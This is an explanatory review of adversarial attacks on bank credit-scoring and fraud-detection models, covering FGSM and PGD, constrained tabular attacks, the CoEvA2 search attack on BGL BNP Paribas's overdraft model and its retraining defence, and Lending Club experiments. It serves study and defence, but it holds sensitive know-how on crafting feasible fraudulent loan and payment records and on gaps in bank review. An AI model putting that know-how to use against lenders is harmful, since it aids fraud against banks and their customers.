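# Adversarial attacks on transaction models and credit-scoring systems

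## How banks score people and payments, and what an attack on a score is

An adversarial attack on a bank's model is a deliberate, usually small change to the model's input data, chosen to alter its decision. For example, the bank might grant a loan it would have refused, or let through a payment made with a stolen card. Most research on such attacks grew out of work on image classifiers in 2013 and reached banking data a few years later. Lending and payments are obvious places to look for these attacks because someone can gain money from a wrong decision.

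### Two decisions, two kinds of data

A *credit-scoring model* uses an applicant's data to estimate whether they will repay a loan or an overdraft (a negative balance that the bank allows on a current account). A *fraud detector* estimates whether someone other than the account holder made a payment. Card fraud cost 33.41 billion dollars worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Fraudulent payments are so rare that no bank could afford to have staff check every payment to find them.

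Banks vary in how much they rely on the model alone. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's larger banks, held workshops with 13 of them about their use of AI. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that, by the banks' own account, credit models mostly support a human who makes the decision, except on small retail loans, which banks often approve automatically. Fraud detectors run in real time and raise alerts, which investigators follow up. Banks differ a good deal on what a human in the loop means. At some, it means only that an employee can explain a credit decision if the customer asks.

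A model receives a loan application as a fixed row of *features*, such as income, amount requested, length of the loan and number of open accounts. A payment history is a sequence of *transaction records*, each containing at least an amount, a time and a *merchant category code* (MCC), a standard number for the kind of business paid, such as a pharmacy or a cash machine. The sequence is a little like a text, with records in place of words, but *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) points out that neighbouring records are less closely related than neighbouring words. An extra visit to a pharmacy is therefore much less noticeable than an extra word in a sentence.

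The simplest common model for rows of features is *logistic regression*, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions (is the income above 30,000 euros?) to sort applicants into groups with different shares of defaults. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. *Gradient-boosted trees* are grown one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

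For sequences, researchers often use *recurrent networks*, which process the records in order and update a running summary, stored as a list of numbers, after each one. Two such designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM), use learned gates to control how much of the old summary to keep at each step.

Whatever the model, it outputs a score, which the bank turns into a decision using a threshold. *Threshold-based metrics*, a chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook on card fraud, classifies a payment x as fraudulent if its estimated probability of fraud p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold t. An attacker only needs to move the score across t.

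### Adversarial examples and how to compute one

The term *adversarial example* comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. They found a barely visible change for every image and every network they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, an effect now called *transfer*. Transfer was unreliable. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the error on a second network ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transfer matters for bank models because outsiders can train their own *substitute model*, attack it, and hope that the same attack works on the bank's model.

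Later work mostly fixes a budget ε for the change and asks for any wrong answer within it. An adversarial example for an input x with true label y is then an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single feature.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, finds such an x′ in one step. Training gives every model a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. Its derivative with respect to the input, the gradient ∇ₓL, shows for each feature which direction raises the loss, and FGSM moves every feature by ε in that direction:

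x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls the result back into the permitted region:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here Π returns the nearest point in x + S, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also wrote defence and attack as a single problem of choosing θ to minimise the average of the largest loss that any change in S can cause. *Adversarial training* puts this into practice by training the model on adversarial examples with their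 correct labels. It protects only against changes in the S the defender chose, and what S should be is much less clear for a loan application than for a photograph.

A small scoring model with invented numbers illustrates the FGSM step. It has three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and estimates the probability of default as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of the features minus 1.2. The bank refuses credit when p is above 0.5.

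| Feature | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount requested (1 = 40,000 euros) | +2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of card limit in use | +3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Yearly income (1 = 100,000 euros) | −4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Before the attack, z = 1.2 + 2.1 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.5, so p = 0.62 and the bank refuses. Suppose this applicant would default, so y = 1. For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is (p − y) times the weights, here −0.38 · (2, 3, −4) = (−0.76, −1.13, 1.51), and its signs are (−, −, +). With ε = 0.1, the first two features fall by 0.1 and income rises by 0.1. This lowers z by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 · 9 = 0.9. Now z = −0.4 and p = 0.40, so the bank lends. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so no other change of at most 0.1 per feature moves z further.

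The same arithmetic explains why images are easy to attack. If a linear model has n features whose weights have average size m, the attack shifts its output by εmn while changing each feature by at most ε. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so these small changes can add up to a large shift. A loan application may have only a few dozen fields, and the applicant controls only some of them.

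In the invented case, the share of the card limit in use comes from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories, so the applicant can't change it. With that feature fixed, z falls only to −0.1 and p to 0.475, which is still just low enough for the bank to approve the loan. If the bank also checks income against payslips, the applicant can change only the loan amount, p comes out at 0.57 and the bank refuses. To be approved, the applicant would have to ask for 14,000 euros instead of 24,000, and the bank may well be right to lend that smaller amount.

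Both formulas need a gradient, and tree models have no useful one because a tree's output stays flat and then jumps. Against trees, an attacker has to rely on transfer or on a *search-based attack*, which tries many candidate changes and keeps the best, using only the model's outputs. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that tree-based models dominate both credit scoring and fraud detection at the same 13 banks, with neural networks used mainly for fraud. They warn against generalising from so small a sample, but the finding suggests that the standard gradient-based attacks can't be used directly on the models banks use most.

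### Why an image attack does not carry over to a table

A loan record with slightly altered numbers may be one that no bank could ever receive, whereas almost any photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph. For example, an employment status cannot be 0.9 "employed" and 0.1 "retired", and a customer cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran ordinary PGD on loan records, and none of the results obeyed the rules of the data.

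A *mutable feature* is an input the attacker can change, such as the amount requested. Credit-bureau records, the platform's own risk scores and the account's history are not mutable, at least for an outsider. A *domain constraint* is a rule that every real record obeys. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) restricts the term to relationships between features, such as an instalment that matches the loan's amount, rate and duration, but here it also covers limits on single features, such as an age that cannot be negative. A *feasible adversarial example* changes the decision, stays within the budget ε, obeys all domain constraints and differs from the original only in mutable features.

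Feasible here means only that such a record could exist. Experiments rarely test whether a lender would detect a false one, for example by phoning the employer. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans, notes that its FGSM and PGD attacks do not fully capture feasibility, borrowers' incentives or the checks lenders carry out.

A small change is also harder to define for a table row than for an image, where people can see whether a change is noticeable and the norm roughly approximates their judgment. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, gives the example of an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. The change is minimal by count because it affects only one field of many, but the row now describes a different applicant. Small changes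 can also break the statistical pattern of the data as a whole. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that records altered with FGSM drift visibly away from the distribution of a census dataset, far enough for an outlier check to catch them.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, tried to judge how noticeable a change is by an expert's attention instead of by the eye. A loan officer checks salary closely but barely looks at the number of pets, so a false number of pets is less likely to be noticed. Their attack, LowProFool, weights each feature's change by how closely an expert would check that feature, and looks for a wrong decision while keeping the weighted total low. On four credit datasets, it changed the decision about 95% of the time, or 86% on the hardest one, compared with 0%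 to 59% for FGSM. Its changes were 1.7 times larger than those of DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, but they fell on fields that mattered less to an expert.

Ballet and colleagues, however, guessed what an expert would check from each feature's correlation with the outcome, without any expert taking part. They also dropped unordered categories. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that several such measures of imperceptibility exist and that nobody had compared any of them with human judgement, even though manual checks by staff can stop an attack. Claims that a change to a loan file is imperceptible therefore rest, for now, on a formula.

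### Who might attack, and with what access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by what they know. In a *white-box* attack, they know everything about the model. In a *black-box* attack, they know almost nothing about how it works inside and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know which features the model uses, which NIST singles out as important in finance. White-box tests make sense as a worst case, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. Of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogued, 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and 6 are grey-box.

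A loan applicant has close to black-box access. The applicant controls the loan amount, the term and any details the bank does not verify, and learns only whether the loan was approved, perhaps once every few months. Attacks that need thousands of queries are therefore impractical. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that banks keep their scoring rules secret partly because they fear manipulation. People still guess at the rules, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points to the large amount of online advice on how to raise a credit score.

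A broker who files applications for hundreds of clients sees many more of a lender's decisions than a single applicant does. With enough decisions, the broker can train a substitute model on them and probe that instead of the lender's model.

Thieves with card details can choose the amount, shop and time of a payment, but they cannot change the owner's payment history and may not know what it contains. Each declined payment gives them information but also brings the card closer to being blocked, so they learn by trying many cards rather than one.

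An insider may know the features, the threshold or the whole model. Insiders can include a cloud provider's staff as well as the bank's own, since the ECB found in its workshops that banks mostly build these models themselves but often host them in the cloud. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so a weakness that any of these attackers finds probably lasts until the bank retrains or replaces the model.

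### Lying, gaming and becoming a better risk

If an applicant lies about their income on a form, the bank can expose the lie by checking a payslip. A customer whose payment history feeds the score can instead make real purchases of a kind the model associates with good payers. Every record is then true, so the bank has nothing to disprove. An applicant who raises their score by paying off old debts, however, deserves the better score.

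Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish *gaming*, which changes the prediction but not the outcome (here, repayment), from *improvement*, which changes both. A lie would count as gaming under this definition. *Strategic Classification* uses the word more narrowly, for methods that break no rules but bring an unintended advantage. The example in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* fits that use, since an applicant holds several credit cards because the score rewards it, though the cards have no bearing on repayment. The narrower definition is more convenient for banking because verification works against lies but does little against purchases made to raise a score.

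The same act can be gaming or improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense. Suppose people who save every month repay more often. If savings carry them through a bad month, an applicant who starts to save becomes a better risk. If a secure job explains both the saving and the repaying, starting to save changes only the applicant's score. Ordinary loan data show who saved and who repaid, but not whether the saving caused the repayment. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing models that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes the lender's aim as making few bad loans and many good ones, including loans to people who have improved. A model that resists every change in an applicant's data turns those people away.

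Experiments with adversarial examples keep the original label y after changing the input, so an applicant who would have defaulted still counts as a defaulter. This is correct when the change is a false income, but it may not be when the change is a smaller loan, which the applicant might repay. A reported success rate on loan data can therefore include changes after which approval was the correct decision.

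### Measuring a detector and an attack

Fraud is so rare that the share of correct decisions is close to useless as a measure of a fraud detector. If 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that lets every payment through is right 99.9% of the time.

*ROC AUC* is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, here a fraud, above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to 100 honest payments, the next highest to all 10 frauds, and the lowest to the other 9,890 honest payments. Each fraud outranks 9,890 of the 9,990 honest payments, so ROC AUC is 0.99. But an investigator who works down the list from the top goes through 100 false alarms before reaching the first fraud, and only 10 of the first 110 alerts are real.

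*PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects that experience. Precision is the share of alerts that are real frauds, and recall is the share of frauds caught. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each fraud found. Here the precisions are 1/101, 2/102 and so on up to 10/110, and their average is about 0.05. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* calls ROC AUC the most widely used measure for fraud detectors but poorly suited to them. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC for the same reason. ROC AUC is less misleading for loans, where defaults are much more common than frauds are among payments.

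The usual measure of an attack is its *success rate*, the share of attempted examples that end in a wrong decision. This rate overstates the attack's effect if some of the starting records were already misclassified. If it ignores domain constraints, it can be high even when no feasible example exists. To measure transfer, Dyrmishi and colleagues take only the examples that succeeded against the substitute and report the share that also succeed against the target.

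### Three public datasets

Banks seldom publish customer data, so studies reuse the same few public datasets. The main loan dataset comes from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. The version Zeng and colleagues use contains 1,340,968 loans, about 20% of them in default. Its fields have known meanings and obey explicit rules.

The IEEE-CIS dataset contains 590,540 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The payment company Vesta supplied them for a public contest that, according to NVIDIA, ran from July to October 2019.

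The European card data cover two days in September 2013 and include 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%. In *creditcard*, their description of the dataset, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) explain that they kept the time and amount of each transaction but, for confidentiality, replaced the other features with 28 mathematical combinations of them, labelled V1 to V28. Researchers can easily lower V14 by 0.1, but nobody outside the project can tell what a thief would have to buy to cause that change.

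## The overdraft-approval system at BGL BNP Paribas

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, attacked a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses to decide which overdrafts to allow. Most researchers who attack scoring models train the model themselves on public data, and the team knew of no earlier adversarial attack on an industrial financial system. The bank's data science lab worked on the study with the University of Luxembourg. The team concluded that the bank ran a high risk and that retraining made the model immune to their attack, but the experiments support only weaker versions of both claims.

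### How the bank decides on an overdraft

When a payment would take an account below zero, the bank's payment engine sends the request to the model, which either approves it or recommends refusal. The model uses 46 features, which the bank derives from a dozen data sources. Approved payments go ahead automatically. An employee reviews the rest and can overrule the model.

The system processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. The bank labels each approved request by checking whether the customer repaid the overdraft in time. For refused requests, it uses the customer's later transactions to estimate whether they would have repaid.

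The lab wanted a fast model that staff could explain, so it chose a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight questions deep, though it is debatable how well anyone can explain the combined output of 500 trees. It trained the forest on 275,000 requests and tested it on the other 125,000. On the test data, ROC AUC was 0.88 and accuracy was 0.80, which means the model got about 25,000 requests wrong without any attack. Both figures were 0.99 on the training data, so much of what the forest learned does not carry over to new requests.

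### Which requests could exist

Ghamizi and colleagues wrote the domain constraints in a small formal language. With v for a feature and c for a constant, a rule φ and a numerical expression ψ take these forms:

φ := φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | v ⪰ ψ | v ∈ {c₁, …, cₖ}

ψ := c | v | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A rule can join two rules with "and", compare a feature with an expression (⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >), or restrict a feature to a list of values. An expression is a constant, a feature, or two expressions joined by ⊕ (which stands for any of +, −, ×, ÷).

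A confidentiality agreement kept the real features secret, so the paper gives substitutes of similar complexity. A customer's risk level must be a whole number from 1 to 10. The debt rate must equal monthly loan repayments divided by monthly income. The payment must exceed the balance, because otherwise there is no overdraft to approve. The language has no "if", but arithmetic can sometimes replace it. For example, the rule salary = salary × (1 − unemployed) forces the salary to zero when the unemployed field is 1 and has no effect when it is 0.

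Of the 46 features, 16 are mutable. The other 30 include the risk level, which the bank sets, and all figures that sum up a customer's history over time. With f for the model and x₀ for a real request that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for

x* = argmin ‖x − x₀‖ₚ

subject to f(x) = 1 − f(x₀), with x obeying φ and agreeing with x₀ on every immutable feature. This version has no budget ε and asks for the smallest change that works.

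### Three existing attacks and no feasible result

The researchers first tried attacks that ignore the constraints. One of these, from Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), works on a single decision tree. It changes the record to flip the answers to the tree's yes-or-no questions until the tree's decision changes. Ghamizi and colleagues extended it to the forest by applying it to one tree after another until the forest's decision changed.

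The other two, PGD and CW2, need a gradient, which a forest does not have. (CW2, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change, measured in straight-line distance, that alters the decision.) The team therefore trained a neural network as a substitute, using the same inputs as the forest and the forest's decisions as labels, so that it learned to imitate the forest, including its mistakes. PGD and CW2 can run on such a network, and there was some reason to expect the adversarial examples they produced to work on the forest too. In tests on handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues found that a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of model used to create them.

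| Attack | Changed the decision | Changed it with a feasible record | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

The attacks look like a serious problem for the bank in the first column but no threat at all in the second. The features depend on one another, so an attack that lowers a customer's monthly repayments without recalculating the debt rate produces a record that contradicts itself. If the distances use the same 0-to-1 scale as the formal problem, two records with 46 features can be at most √46, or about 6.8, apart. The average result of the Papernot attack would then be outside the range of possible values.

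*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) also described an exact attack on forests. It turned the search for an adversarial record into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear rules in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question in the forest, such as "is income below 30,000?", becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. Linear rules keep the answers consistent (an income below 20,000 is also below 30,000) and place each record in exactly one leaf per tree. Another rule requires the leaves' values to add up to the wrong decision. A solver then finds the smallest change that meets all the rules.

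This method showed that boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool of the seven models tested on images of the digits 2 and 6, although they were among the most accurate. So a forest's lack of a gradient makes attacks harder to construct, but it doesn't make the forest robust.

The exact method accepts extra rules as long as they are linear, which a ratio of two changing features is not. It can also be slow, since the problem is NP-complete in the worst case. Ghamizi and colleagues tried it on HELOC, a public credit dataset with half as many features as the bank's and simple rules that involve at most two features each. After 20 hours it had not found one feasible adversarial example. (They describe it as using a SAT solver, which is a different kind of tool, so their version may not have been quite the original.)

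### How CoEvA2 searches

The team's own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly discards the worse records from a population of candidates and recombines and alters the rest. It is a grey-box attack because the attacker needs to know the features and the model's output probabilities, but nothing about the trees.

The search starts from one real request that the bank rightly refused and runs as follows.

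1. Make 40 copies of the request and give each random values for the 16 mutable features, within their permitted ranges and categories. The candidates may still break rules that link several features.
2. Give every candidate a fitness score, where lower is better.
3. Compare candidates in pairs and keep the better one of each pair, which leaves 20.
4. Pair up the survivors and create two offspring from each pair, bringing the population back to 40. For a numerical feature, the offspring's values lie around those of the parents. Parents with 2,000 and 3,000 might produce 1,900 and 3,100.
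5. Alter each mutable feature of each offspring with probability 1/16, so that on average one feature per offspring changes.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 10,000 generations. Keep the members of the last generation that obey all the rules.

The fitness score combines four objectives:

fitness(x) = 2·f₁(x) + 1·f₂(x) + 100·f₃(x) + 1,000·f₄(x).

Here f₁ is the model's probability for the correct decision, which is refusal. f₂ is the straight-line distance from the original request. f₃ is 1 divided by the overdraft amount, so larger overdrafts score better. f₄ is the average of the scaled penalties for breaking the rules. The program writes each rule as C(x) ≥ 0, so 3v ≥ w, for instance, becomes 3v − w ≥ 0. If C(x) is negative, its size is the penalty.

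The researchers chose the weights to match the bank's priorities. The rules come first because an impossible record is useless, and the amount of money at stake comes second. An example with two invented candidates shows the effect of the weights. It measures the amount as a share of the largest overdraft the bank permits, and the model refuses when the probability of refusal is above 0.4.

| | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
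|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal (f₁) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Distance from the real request (f₂) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 / amount (f₃) | 100 | 1/0.50 = 2.00 | 1/0.80 = 1.25 |
| Average rule violation (f₄) | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Fitness | | 0.6 + 0.4 + 200 + 20 = 221.0 | 1.2 + 0.9 + 125 + 0 = 127.1 |

B scores far better than A, although the model would still refuse it. Repairing A's broken rule would lower its score by 20 points to 201.0 and make it a successful attack, meaning a feasible record that the model approves, but B would still score better. The refusal probability can change the score by at most two points, so the search first looks for a feasible record with a huge overdraft and only then tries to get it approved.

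In the published runs where the attack succeeded, the candidates satisfied the rules after about 100 generations and then reached the largest permitted overdraft within 200. The refusal probability settled at around 0.35, just below the threshold. Ghamizi and colleagues reported that other ways of setting the weights brought only limited improvement. Simonetto and colleagues later replaced the weighted sum with MoEvA2, a search that treats the objectives separately.

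### What the search found

For the main experiment, the team randomly drew 4,000 starting points from the 19,274 test requests that the model had correctly refused. They ran CoEvA2 once on each, along with versions that lacked some of the objectives and a Papernot attack they had adapted to the constraints. The adapted attack did not change immutable features, respected the limits on single features, and tried to update features that depended on the ones it changed. Overdrafts of 1,000 currency units or less did not count as worthwhile.

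| Method | Obeyed the rules | Changed the decision | Did both | Did both, above 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Papernot attack | 0.20% | 25.85% | 0% | 0% |
| Search on rules only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 without distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 without amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Full CoEvA2 | 58.90% | 27.10% | 17.20% | 8.45% |

Oddly, the search that optimised only for obeying the rules never found a record that obeyed them all. Its candidates started at random values and nothing steered them towards the real request, and some ended up at distances of over 1,000. The distance objective probably matters so much because the original request obeys all the rules, so records close to it are more likely to obey them too. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the rules-only search ran for 1,000 generations by the paper's tally, a tenth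 as many as CoEvA2.

The main result is the 8.45%, or about one customer in twelve. It is not directly comparable to the 74.86% for the original Papernot attack, because that figure covers all correctly classified test requests, including good ones that the attack turned into refusals, while CoEvA2 had to turn refusals into approvals.

Ghamizi and colleagues also report more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but these are mostly the same 338 or so successes counted up to 40 times each. The attack succeeded for 8.45% of 4,000 customers, which is 338 (the paper also gives 341), and 338 final populations of 40 come to 13,520 records.

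The paper gives less attention to the version without the amount objective, which may deserve more. This version found feasible records that the model approved for nearly one in five refused customers, always for overdrafts too small to count. A thief with one account would gain little from this, but one with access to hundreds of accounts might find it worthwhile.

### How high is the risk?

The researchers say their examples reveal "a high risk for the banking system", but the level of risk depends on who could carry out the attack. One run scores 40 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, or 400,000 queries for one customer, and eleven out of twelve runs fail. The bank's system took 30 months to receive that many requests from all customers. Stopping after 200 generations would still take 8,000 queries, and no customer can attempt 8,000 overdrafts without someone noticing.

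The attack is realistic for an insider who can copy the forest, and perhaps for an outsider with a good substitute. The team's 4,000 runs took about 24 days on six processor cores, or under nine minutes per customer. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to train substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and adversarial examples built with the substitutes fooled those classifiers 96% and 89% of the time. Ghamizi and colleagues ran CoEvA2 on the bank's forest itself, so it is an open question whether records it builds on a substitute would also fool the forest.

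CoEvA2 also uses the model's probabilities, while a customer learns only whether the payment went through. Dyrmishi and colleagues call attacks that use the probabilities score-based and attacks that use only the outcome decision-based. Hiding the scores would stop CoEvA2 in its present form, but not decision-based attacks. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents one for tabular data that also works on tree-based models.

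A harder problem for the attacker is that CoEvA2 edits features directly, which nobody outside the bank can do. A customer can make a payment, move money in or out, or give false details. Each payment changes the balance and the averages and totals that the bank computes from the account's history. CoEvA2 holds those history features fixed while it changes the others, so it may find a record that no series of payments could produce. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo et al., 2023) deals with this for card fraud by changing the raw fields and carrying each change through to the aggregated features. Nothing similar exists for the overdraft system. Since its features are secret, outsiders can't judge how hard the 16 mutable ones are to change in practice. The bank verified many of the examples, but the CoEvA2 paper does not describe the check.

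Ghamizi and colleagues consider a third party who can alter both the requested amount and the customer's profile. An attacker with that much access to the bank's records may well have easier ways to steal.

The changes were also large. In the successful runs, the distance from the original request was about 0.9, on a scale where moving one feature across its entire range counts as 1. The amount alone could account for most of that distance, because every successful run ended at the largest overdraft the system permits. A rule that sends all very large overdrafts to an employee, whatever the model's score, would have caught every successful run.

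As the paper describes the process, the bank's human review would have caught none of these attacks, because employees see only the requests that the model would refuse. Their review helps good customers whom the model has misjudged, and it limits the harm if an attacker tries to get someone else's payment refused. But an attacker who wants money needs a wrong approval, and no one reviews approvals. The bank finds out only when the customer fails to repay. Checking a random sample of approvals would at least show whether such attacks occur.

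### Does retraining the forest help?

To defend the system, the team labelled 4,000 of the adversarial examples as requests to refuse and retrained the forest with them. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 refused requests not used in the retraining, and it failed on every one.

The test was fair in that the researchers ran a new search against the new forest, using its probabilities, rather than just replaying old examples. The attack failed in all 4,000 attempts, so its true success rate is very likely below 0.1%. But the researchers used the same weights and number of generations as before. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a defence needs testing against attacks adapted to it, and nobody tried one here.

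All the successful runs ended at the maximum overdraft, so the examples used for retraining probably had that in common. A forest could learn to refuse them simply by treating any request for the maximum as suspicious. CoEvA2 would then fail every time, because its weights drive it to the maximum whatever the model has learned. But an attacker who asked for 5,000 units might find the retrained forest as easy to fool as the old one. The published results don't show whether this is the case, but running the search again with a cap on the amount would.

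The paper also doesn't report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests. A forest that refuses more requests is harder to attack, but it also sends more honest customers to the employees, creating work the bank built the system to avoid.

In the meantime, the researchers suggested running both forests side by side. If the old one approves an overdraft and the new one refuses it, they consider the request likely to be an adversarial example. That seems too confident, because two models that are each wrong about a fifth of the time will disagree fairly often without any attacker. The bank handles roughly 13,000 requests a month, so if the forests disagreed in this way on only 1% of them, the rule would flag 130 a month.

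Studies of other tree models give mixed evidence on how well such retraining protects them. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees over 1,000 rounds and added new adversarial examples in each round, more than 11 million in all. Each example changed at most 28 of an image's 784 pixels, by any amount. The resulting model was the hardest of all those tested to fool by changing a few pixels, and it lost no accuracy. But it was easier to fool than before when measured by the three other distances, which account for the size of the changes.

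In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity data, boosted trees retrained on examples from one search-based attack became somewhat more robust to two others on a network-intrusion dataset. But elsewhere in the study, retraining made a model slightly more vulnerable to an attack that had barely worked on it before.

*Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a doctoral thesis written with the same bank, provides the closest comparison. On public loan data, retraining a random forest reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 41.51% to 3.90%. For a random forest that detects malware, retraining reduced the rate only from 39.30% to 37.69%.

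Simonetto also tested adversarial training on the bank's own transactions, this time with five neural networks designed for tabular data and a stronger attack that combines gradients with search. The figures are each network's refusal rate, in percent, on transactions that should be refused, before and after the attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3 before, 43.3 after | 75.8 before, 75.5 after |
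| STG | 73.4 before, 73.0 after | 77.5 before, 77.4 after |
| TabNet | 78.3 before, 26.2 after | 0.8 before, 0.8 after |
| TabTransformer | 23.6 before, 19.2 after | 13.6 before, 10.5 after |
| VIME | 73.9 before, 8.1 after | 72.7 before, 1.2 after |

Adversarial training worked very well for RLN, and STG was already hard to fool without it. But after adversarial training, TabNet approved more than 99% of the transactions it should have refused, with no attacker involved, and VIME became even easier to fool. These are neural networks, so the results don't carry over directly to the forest. They still show that a bank has to measure how adversarial training affects its own model, including on ordinary requests, before relying on it.

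Other defences start from what the attacker can do. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) formally describe the attacker's abilities and choose each split in a decision tree to keep the loss low under attack. On three public datasets, their ensembles were accurate and almost unaffected by the attacks. The bank's list of 16 mutable features provides part of such a description, but the bank would have to add how far an attacker can change each one. It might need to guard only a few of them closely, since Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, observe that adversarial examples for tree ensembles tend to change the same small set of features.

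The Luxembourg team planned to automate the defence in the longer term. In *Securing Bank Industry AI Against Adversaries*, a project page from the university's research centre, SnT, Maxime Cordy describes a tool that would generate new adversarial examples and automatically use them to improve the model. The bank's security policy makes this difficult because, according to Simonetto, it forbids feeding live data to a model without manual checks. A transaction's true label takes about ten days to arrive, and a new model needs another four weeks to go into service. If an attacker found a way past the forest, the bank would therefore need more than a month to learn from the first bad overdrafts and deploy a retrained model.

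## Loan scoring on Lending Club data with attacks that keep records consistent

The bank's features in the overdraft project are secret, so nobody outside it can rerun its attacks or dispute its rules. Lending Club's loans are public, and Simonetto and colleagues, from the same university, used them to build a test whose rules anyone can inspect. Their search-based attack got 97% of the bad loans it tried past a neural network, while their gradient-based attack got only 10% past. Later work by the same group closed much of that gap, but only for some models and some kinds of rule.

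### The loans and their rules

Lending Club's raw file has 151 columns for each loan. Simonetto and colleagues kept only loans marked "fully paid" or "charged off" (the lender had given up on repayment). They removed columns with many missing values and any column a lender could not fill in when the borrower applied. They warn that most prepared versions of this dataset include features that reveal the outcome, which makes the prediction trivial.

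The data had 47 features after each categorical feature was split into yes-or-no columns. Later papers also give the number as 28, which is probably the count before that step. A small neural network and a random forest of 125 trees both reached a ROC AUC of 0.72, so neither separates good borrowers from bad ones very well. The file contains only loans that Lending Club granted. When a model "refuses" a loan in these experiments, it predicts that one of these loans will not be repaid. The experiments don't show how the models would treat applicants whom Lending Club turned away.

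The domain constraints come in three groups. Each of the 47 features must stay between its lowest and highest values in the training data, which gives 94 limits. The attacker cannot change the 19 features that Lending Club controls, which leaves 28, or 60%, open to change. Ten more rules link features to one another, of which three are linear and seven are nonlinear.

That is probably more freedom than a real applicant has. One of the ten rules is that a customer cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. This rule only restricts attacks that can change at least one of the two numbers, but in practice both come from a credit bureau.

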